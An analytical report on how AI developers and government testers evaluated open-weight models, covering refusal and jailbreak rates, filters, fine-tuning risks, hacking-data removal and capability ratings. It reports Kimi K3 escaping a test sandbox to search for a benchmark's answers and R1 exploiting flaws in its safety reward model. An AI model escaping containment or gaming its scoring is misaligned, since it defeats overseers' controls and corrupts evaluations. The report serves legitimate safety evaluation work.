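Some of Meta's best refusal scores came from testing the whole hosted system rather than the model alone. In April, the deployed Muse Spark scored 98.0% on a biology refusal test and 99.4% on a chemical agents one. Meta marked both results with an asterisk to show this difference. They are good evidence of how Meta AI behaves, but weaker evidence of how a downloaded copy would behave.

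In one test, Meta gave figures for both the model alone and Meta AI. Attackers seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded in 9.0% of attempts against the model and 8.2% against Meta AI, so nearly all the resistance in that test came from the weights. But on StrongREJECT v2, a broader jailbreak test, automated attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded against Muse Spark in 44.6% of cases.

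Muse Spark 1.1 did much better on StrongREJECT v2, where attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the July report lists the older model at 25.2% rather than 44.6%, and Meta had probably changed the attacks or the scoring. Meta ran these later robustness tests without system-level defences, so they are more informative about a downloaded copy. They still cover only attacks through prompts and tools, not fine-tuning.

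The "moderate or lower" rating of Muse Spark 1.1 is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if its weights were public. The rating depends on refusals, which can be removed, and on monitoring, which covers only Meta's own service. The rating before mitigation is a better guide for deciding whether to publish the weights.

### Muse Glimmer: a model rated on its abilities

On 10 August Meta announced a new focus on open-weight models, released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta made the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, whose model card gave no figures for the most serious risks.

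The testing firm Artificial Analysis had access before the release, but to measure general ability, not safety. Its *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports scores of 35 for Glimmer and 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 on the firm's index of general ability.

In the model card, Meta says that Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under its framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three domains. Meta directly tested only the chemical and biological risks. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six benchmarks and about level with two open-weight models of its own size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". The bottleneck tests led to the same rating, but the card contains no scores for them.

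Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control, reasoning that Glimmer is weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had been rated "moderate or lower" in both. For cybersecurity this is partly reasonable, because the earlier rating rested mostly on the first model's lack of ability. But Meta had also cited that model's refusals and its own monitoring for cyber misuse, and it cannot monitor what people do with Glimmer on their own computers.

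A rating based on a model's low ability is a better reason to publish its weights than one based on its refusals, because the rating still holds after someone removes the refusals. But further training could raise that ability, and Glimmer is easy to work with. Its compressed version runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Meta also published the full-precision weights "for fine-tuning and research". The compressed version alone had 136,783 downloads in one month.

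In the Glimmer card, Meta does not describe testing the model with its refusals removed or after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had published a worst-case test of this kind for gpt-oss a year earlier.

The card also has little on Glimmer's safeguards. Meta trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers and penalise violations of Meta's policies. The card doesn't include the rate at which Glimmer refuses requests about weapons or hacking. It does report that prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads, succeeded 28.4% of the time, against 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs, and it advises developers to add their own protections.

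### The Muse Spark 1.2 weights

Meta kept its promise a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it published the weights as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.2 are the same model. By then Meta had a newer closed version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Wheatley (2026) covered in early September in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*.

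Muse Spark 1.2 is a harder case than Glimmer because it succeeds a model that Meta had placed at or near high risk in two domains. According to the developer site Tenten, Artificial Analysis gave it a general score of about 56.8, up from 53.2 for version 1.1. Most of the gain was in working as an agent, and its coding score rose by less than a point. These scores give no reason to think that its dangerous abilities had shrunk.

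The safety section of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. Meta wrote that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also evaluated the most severe risks under what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement contains no safety scores, but Meta referred readers to the model card for them and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

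Meta could have reached that conclusion in several ways, and it did not explain in the announcement which one it used:

- It may have found that the model's abilities were below the high-risk threshold even without safeguards. That would be the most reassuring answer, though it would need explaining after the July result for version 1.1.
- It may have counted the additional safety training as the mitigation that lowered the risk. In that case the rating depends on how well the training survives fine-tuning, and only a test of altered versions can measure that.
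- It may have judged that models such as Kimi K3 already offered attackers as much, as it had argued for Glimmer. The rating would then depend on the comparison, and on whether the other models were themselves safe to release.

If Meta relied on the additional training, it used an option that its 2025 framework had left open for a high-risk model. Testing the model with its refusals removed and testing it after malicious fine-tuning would help show how much risk remains without those refusals, but the announcement describes neither test. Meta could have run the first, because it had built a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training three months earlier.

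Changing the model is also part of its intended use. Meta told developers that they could "easily further customize" it, and PyTorch released tools for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same day. The model's size makes customizing it somewhat harder. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta advertised that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it, but retraining it would usually take far more memory.

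### Meta's case for opening the weights

Meta's argument for open weights in 2026 was mainly about power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied Glimmer, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, arguing that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not worked well in the past. He also argues that open models become safer because more people can work on improving them, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese article on the essay. In October Meta added that open releases help safety research across the field and give people the freedom to run advanced models at home.

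The argument about power is serious, and it holds even if an open model's refusals can be removed. Someone could accept that a few people will misuse an open model and still prefer that to a world in which three or four companies control the technology. The argument is strongest where the same model helps attackers and defenders about equally. In cybersecurity, for instance, a company can use Muse Spark Open to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because defending against a new pathogen takes vaccines, equipment and time, which access to the model does not supply.

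Meta does not apply the argument to everything it builds. In an earlier letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, it wrote that it would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that Meta launched shortly before or after the Muse Spark weights came out, remains closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

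## What did DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai test and publish?

DeepSeek published detailed safety results for R1, a reasoning model whose weights it released in January 2025. It tested R1 with ordinary harmful requests and with jailbreaks, and reported many results with and without the filter on its own service. The evaluation sections of its 2026 report on the far more capable V4 models contain no safety results.

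Moonshot published a red-teaming comparison for Kimi K2 in 2025. In October 2026 it reported how much hacking ability Kimi K3.1 Pro lost because Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Alibaba released filter models called Qwen3Guard, which screen the requests sent to other models and the answers those models give. Z.ai published no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

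| Release | Safety results published | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Rates of unsafe answers, with and without DeepSeek's filter | As released; jailbreak |
| DeepSeek V4 | None in the evaluation sections | None |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Accuracy of the filters at recognising harmful text | Does not test a Qwen chat model |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Red-teaming comparison with other open-weight models | As released; jailbreak |
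| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Hacking score | As released, compared with a version trained without the data removal |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | None on hacking, agent security or safeguards | None |

None of these results comes from a version with its refusals removed or from malicious fine-tuning.

### DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1

DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in *Nature* in September 2025. It was the first peer-reviewed study of R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models for the publication, which is rare for an AI company according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

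The safety tests are in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek published the weights.

R1 has safeguards in the weights and on DeepSeek's service. To train the model itself to answer safely, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and used them to train a second model that scores answers for safety. It then rewarded R1 for answers that scored well. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use encouraged R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring.

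The safeguard on DeepSeek's service, which the company calls a risk control system, works in three steps:

1. After each turn of a conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords.
2. If a keyword matches, the software sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to check the answer against 11 safety standards.
3. The system decides from this review whether to withdraw the answer.

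A harmful request that contains none of the keywords never reaches the second step. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives to V3, so other developers can copy that part. It also recommended that anyone who offers R1 as a service add something similar, though someone who runs R1 privately can ignore the recommendation.

### Public benchmarks

DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on six public benchmarks, which cover subjects such as violence, fraud, self-harm and discrimination. One of them also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions. DeepSeek ran two of the benchmarks itself and took the scores for the other four from HELM, an independent evaluation platform.

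R1's average safety score was 95.0% with the risk control system and 85.9% without it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 94.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B averaged 95.3%.

The second average depends on a single benchmark. DeepSeek gave a separate score for the model alone only on HarmBench, where R1 fell from 89.3% to 35.0%. It used the same five scores for the rest of both averages:

(97.5 + 96.6 + 96.2 + 95.3 + 94.8 + 35.0) ÷ 6 = 85.9

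DeepSeek attributed R1's low HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 would write out the lyrics of a well-known song. That is much less serious than helping with a weapon, but DeepSeek did not publish how many of the failures were of this kind.

R1's visible reasoning also lowered its HarmBench score, which rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when DeepSeek counted only the final answer. So R1 sometimes wrote harmful material while working towards an acceptable answer. A company that hosts the model can hide that text, but anyone who downloads R1 can read it.

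### DeepSeek's own questions and jailbreaks

DeepSeek also wrote its own test. It divided safety problems into 28 types and wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each. It then translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the answers as safe, unsafe or rejected. On a sample of answers, its labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time.

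For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined these questions at random with 2,232 templates designed to get round a model's refusals.

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary questions (%) | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks (%) | Rejected, jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
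| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak attempts on its own, and to 4.3% with the risk control system. Most of the resistance therefore came from software that is not included with the weights. Someone who tested only DeepSeek's app could have judged the model much safer than the downloaded version is.

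The filter also had a downside for ordinary users. On the plain questions, it cut unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but raised rejections by 21.7 points, so the share of safe, informative answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%.

DeepSeek concluded that R1's safety was "generally at a moderate level", comparable to GPT-4o's. That conclusion is fair for ordinary questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%, but much too generous for jailbreaks, where the rates were 85.9% and 30.4%. Part of the jailbreak gap may come from how the tests were set up, because the results for other companies' models include any filters those companies use.

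DeepSeek attributed the greater weakness of open models to the lack of a risk control system in copies that people run themselves. That doesn't fully explain R1's result, because DeepSeek-V3 also ran without such a system in the same test and gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreaks, less than half of R1's rate. DeepSeek built both models from the same base model, so R1's additional training in reasoning probably made it easier to manipulate.

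DeepSeek's conclusion that R1 performed "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour also holds only for the hosted version. With the risk control system, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1. Without it, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison.

DeepSeek also translated the test into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. In this version, it gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points without the risk control system and 85.9% with it, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even without the system, R1 scored at least 60% in every language, so an attacker could not switch to a language in which it was very weak.

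### What DeepSeek conceded about open weights

DeepSeek acknowledged that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". It also wrote that a jailbreak might produce, for example, plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable. These two risks are the main reasons for testing altered versions of an open-weight model, but DeepSeek's safety evaluation did not include such a test.

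All the safety tests measured whether R1 would answer, or how acceptable the answer was. DeepSeek did not measure how much R1 could help someone write an exploit or plan a biological attack when it did not refuse. The closest evidence is R1's score of 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult physics, chemistry and biology questions that tests scientific knowledge but was not designed to measure danger.

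DeepSeek could have tested R1-Zero on dangerous subjects to get some idea of what R1 could do without its refusals, much as Meta used a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that had no refusal training. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from the same base model as R1 by rewarding correct work on mathematics, coding and logic problems, without the safety rewards it later used for R1. DeepSeek's safety results cover V3 and R1 but not R1-Zero.

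They also leave out six smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, so many more people can run it. R1's results are a poor guide to these models because each started from another company's model, with its own knowledge and safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a comparison with the original Qwen and Llama models would have been useful.

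### DeepSeek V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek published much less about safety in its later reports. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists three limitations in its conclusion, all related to performance: the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models, needed to generate more text to reach answers of the same quality and was worse at complex tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, almost 19 points more than R1. DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning ability was about three to six months behind that of the best closed models.

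DeepSeek tested V4 extensively for usefulness, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents, web search and Chinese writing. Human judges compared V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks from 13 industries. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes.

None of these evaluations measured refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, or help with weapons or hacking. DeepSeek gave no reason for this in its conclusion, which covers the models' complicated design, unexplained aspects of training stability and plans for future work.

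DeepSeek may have run safety tests on V4 without publishing the results. It had created its 1,120 questions to monitor the safety of its models and designed the set to be extended. Running the questions on a new model would take little work compared with the other evaluations. But without published results, readers cannot tell whether most jailbreaks still work on V4, as they did on R1.

### Alibaba's Qwen3Guard filters

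Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models classify text. They come in two types, which *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents as solutions to two problems with earlier filters.

The first problem was that most filters labelled text as either safe or unsafe, although organisations draw that line in different places. Generative Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial". A children's education service could block text with that label, while a service for crime novelists could allow it. The filter can check a user's request or a model's finished answer. It also identifies the type of harm and, for an answer, whether the model refused.

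The second problem was that filters had to wait for a complete answer, by which time a user might already have read something harmful. Stream Qwen3Guard judges the text so far after every token, so the service can stop an answer partway through. DeepSeek's risk control system instead reviews an answer once it is complete and can then withdraw it.

Alibaba compared Qwen3Guard with existing filters on texts in English, Chinese and other languages. It reported F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

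F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with 90% precision and 80% recall, for instance, has an F1 score of about 85% but misses one harmful text in five. The score also counts a missed insult the same as a missed weapon recipe, unless the test scores them separately.

Qwen3Guard protects a service from the model's mistakes and some misuse by customers if the operator installs it and acts on its labels. Like Meta's Llama Guard, it does not change the weights of the model it filters, so a good F1 score does not show how a downloaded Qwen model would behave without the filter.

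Alibaba's filters can also be used to test models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, uses the largest generative version, which has 8 billion parameters, to evaluate text. Smaller versions, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, let a small research group label thousands of answers with little computing power. The filters therefore make it easier for others to run as-released and jailbreak tests, including on Qwen models.

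DeepSeek published one of the more informative results for a Qwen model. In its comparison for R1, Qwen2.5 72B gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of ordinary questions and 29.7% of jailbreaks, which was better than either DeepSeek model did without its filter. This result is only weak evidence about newer Qwen models, which Alibaba trained with different data and methods.

Alibaba does not publish the weights of every Qwen model. For example, it withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its September 2025 flagship. Testing the whole service, including its filters, is a reasonable guide to what users can get from a closed model like this.

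### Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 and K3

Moonshot published a red-teaming comparison alongside Kimi K2 in July 2025. It tested K2 and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, as released, with harmful requests. Some requests were plain, and others were jailbreaks, reworded or extended over several turns to defeat refusals. The tests measured what the models would answer. Moonshot did not report the same tests on a K2 model fine-tuned to comply.

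Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters and came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks. Moonshot later released the weights with a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists details of the company's capability tests, such as the sampling settings and agent software used. These details matter because the same model can score differently when run with different software.

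Two incidents in K3's first months drew attention to hacking. NIST reported that British and US government testers found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits. In August, K3 escaped a test sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and searched the internet for a benchmark's answers.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which the model practises). It tried to keep the model's general coding skills. Moonshot launched the model on its own service on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

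Moonshot did not want its open weights to advance the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, Reuters, 2026). The company also argued that open-weight models can improve security because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that few people examine.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal benchmark in which models had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results for four models:

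| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 |

The comparison between the two K3.1 versions is valuable because it isolates the effect of a safeguard on what the model can do. Few developers publish similar comparisons. Unlike a refusal rate, the result still holds if someone removes the model's refusals.

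Still, the removal had a modest effect. It cut K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 from 57.2 points to 47.7, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The removal may have been more useful than the overall score suggests if the extra failures were mostly on the hardest tasks, but the published totals don't show which tasks they were.

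General coding ability probably explains why so much skill remained. A model has to understand code to find flaws in it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that ability. Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the skill may also have carried over from K3. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and if it filtered only the new material, the weights would still contain what K3 had learned about attacks.

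By Moonshot's standard, the removal worked. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash by 4.8 points, while the released version scored 4.7 points below it. On this test, an attacker who can already use V4.1-Flash would gain little from K3.1 Pro. However, like Meta's comparisons with existing models, this standard loosens with every competitor's release. It allowed Moonshot to publish a model that solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as the one it had published three months earlier.

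### Could fine-tuning restore the lost skill?

Moonshot reported no test of this, as far as the accounts by Constantin and Baptista show. The obvious next experiment would be to fine-tune the released model on hacking material and record how much data and computing power it took to raise the score from 81.0% back to 90.5%, and whether the score kept rising after that.

The version without the removal shows only what K3.1 Pro learned from the material that Moonshot would normally have included. A determined group with the weights could train K3.1 Pro specifically for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so even 90.5% may underestimate the worst case.

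UK AISI's favourable results for data filtering give some reason for optimism, but a model that solves 81% of hacking tasks already has considerable hacking skills, which anyone fine-tuning it would build on.

Hacking is also easier to practise automatically than laboratory work, because software can immediately check whether an exploit succeeded and reward the model, whereas a biology experiment may need people, materials and days of waiting. But few groups have the hardware to train a model with about 3 trillion parameters, so the removal may hold back everyone else until one of those groups publishes a retrained copy.

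### Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.2

Z.ai published a technical report, *GLM-5: from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, with GLM-5 in February 2026. As the subtitle suggests, Z.ai intended the model to work as an agent that writes software. This makes two things particularly relevant: its hacking ability and its agent security, meaning whether an attacker can take control of the agent, for example through prompt injection.

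Z.ai published no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards for the later GLM-5.2, not even a test of how the unmodified model responds to an ordinary harmful request.

System-level safeguards can't easily make up for this. The acknowledgements of *GLM-5* list 21 companies that host the model, including Amazon, Google and Baidu. Any filter that Z.ai runs on its own service does not cover those companies' customers. Each host decides what protection to add, and results for the model alone would help it decide.

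To follow the advice in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, Z.ai would have to test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed and after fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks.

Z.ai may have done some of this testing privately. A company might withhold results because they reveal a weakness, could help attackers or look bad beside a competitor's. Private tests can still lead a developer to change a model or delay its release. But they don't help a hospital or software company decide whether GLM-5.2 is safe enough to use, because outsiders cannot see what Z.ai tested or how the model did.

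Outsiders have filled part of the gap. The British and US testers gave GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the same preliminary hacking tests, and NIST reported that K3 did better. Moonshot supplied the hacking score for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and Meta published chemistry and biology scores for K3. These companies evidently can test one another's open-weight models for dangerous abilities, and a developer needs no more access to run the same tests on its own models.

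## How did US and British government testers measure capabilities?

CAISI published six reports on Chinese open-weight models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them with UK AISI. It compared the models with leading American ones, and in 2026 it also combined each model's results into a single rating. By that rating, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. The lag was shorter in hacking, where CAISI and UK AISI each found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released four months earlier, although GLM-5.2 did less well on UK AISI's longer tests.

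| Published | Model | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
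| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, far below the best US models |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

The GLM-5.3 report was still the latest model assessment on NIST's list of the centre's work in December 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) relay its main finding in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They published their own analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

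### The 2025 reports

For its first report, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The gap between the best American model and DeepSeek V3.1 was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The Kimi K2 Thinking report from NIST has a table of scores for all these models except GPT-5-mini. A selection shows how quickly the Chinese models were improving:

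| Benchmark (% solved) | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (catalogued software flaws) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
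| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 91.8 |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, which fits that assessment, but K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher on another, CVE-Bench. K2 Thinking also beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks in the full table.

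### Running the weights

CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It did not use the developers' services or other hosting companies, so no host's filters affected the results.

The larger models are expensive to test. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a NIST notice seeking companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations.

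A tester who runs the weights can also get the settings wrong and make the model look weaker than it is. To guard against this, CAISI repeated tests for which the developer had published a score. It reproduced DeepSeek's result for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The GLM-5.2 tests also checked the effect of compression, because CAISI used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. It chose that version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to its users.

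These checks use self-contained exam questions. A setup can pass them and still fail on long tasks in which the model works as an agent, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found when it tested GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while the older GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how the software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

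The institute changed all three settings at once, so it could not tell which mattered most. CAISI was less likely to make this error because it followed the developers' recommendations, including those on preserving a model's internal reasoning. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests; scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### Budgets and safeguards

An agent can keep working on a problem for as long as someone pays for it, so a fair comparison needs a limit. CAISI used "weighted tokens", which count the text that the model writes in full and the text that it reads at a discount:

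weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is usually much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. For example, a model might write 400,000 tokens and read 1 million unique ones, with rereading bringing its total input to 15 million. It would use 930,000 weighted tokens (400,000 for output, 230,000 for unique input and 300,000 for total input). That is just within the 1 million limit CAISI set for its main hacking puzzles and one of its programming tests. On ExploitBench, each model could send up to 300 messages per task.

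CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models for the capability tests, so that filters would not hide what the models could do. It left the model-level safeguards in place on every model and did not test any version with its refusals removed. Those remaining safeguards probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's score for writing exploits, since the model refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

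The published gap is therefore a gap in ability. The practical difference for an attacker may be smaller, because ordinary customers get the closed models with their filters on.

### Private tests

Developers train models on internet text that may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, so a model can score well partly from memory. CAISI tries to avoid this by including tests that few people outside the centre have seen. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, has a "semi-private" set of abstract reasoning puzzles that only a limited number of outsiders may have seen.

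The Chinese models did worse on PortBench, a private test, than their public programming scores would suggest. In the evaluation by CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 points behind on PortBench.

Memorised answers could explain this pattern, but so could the difference between the two tests. Rewriting a whole program may separate strong models from weaker ones better than fixing a reported bug does. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the tasks. CAISI promised in May 2026 to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

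Using private tests also exposes a government tester to the suspicion that it picked ones that make foreign models look bad. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select any based on results. That rules out dropping a test after seeing an inconvenient score, but the original choice of tests still affects the outcome. The suspicion matters less for hacking, because the two main hacking benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report are public.

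### How the rating works

CAISI combines the results with a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ (theta) and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% as ability increases relative to difficulty, and falls towards zero as it decreases. CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results.

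The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability affects the ratio of their odds. CAISI converts abilities to a scale, like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points correspond to ten times the odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

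DeepSeek V4 Pro has a rating of 800 and GPT-5.5 has 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, because 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93% of the time.

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Implied chance for GPT-5.5 |
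|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio between 11 and 18.

The method lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI also used it to estimate that V4 Pro would score 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, after running the model on only some of them. CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only hacking benchmark among the nine in that report's results table.

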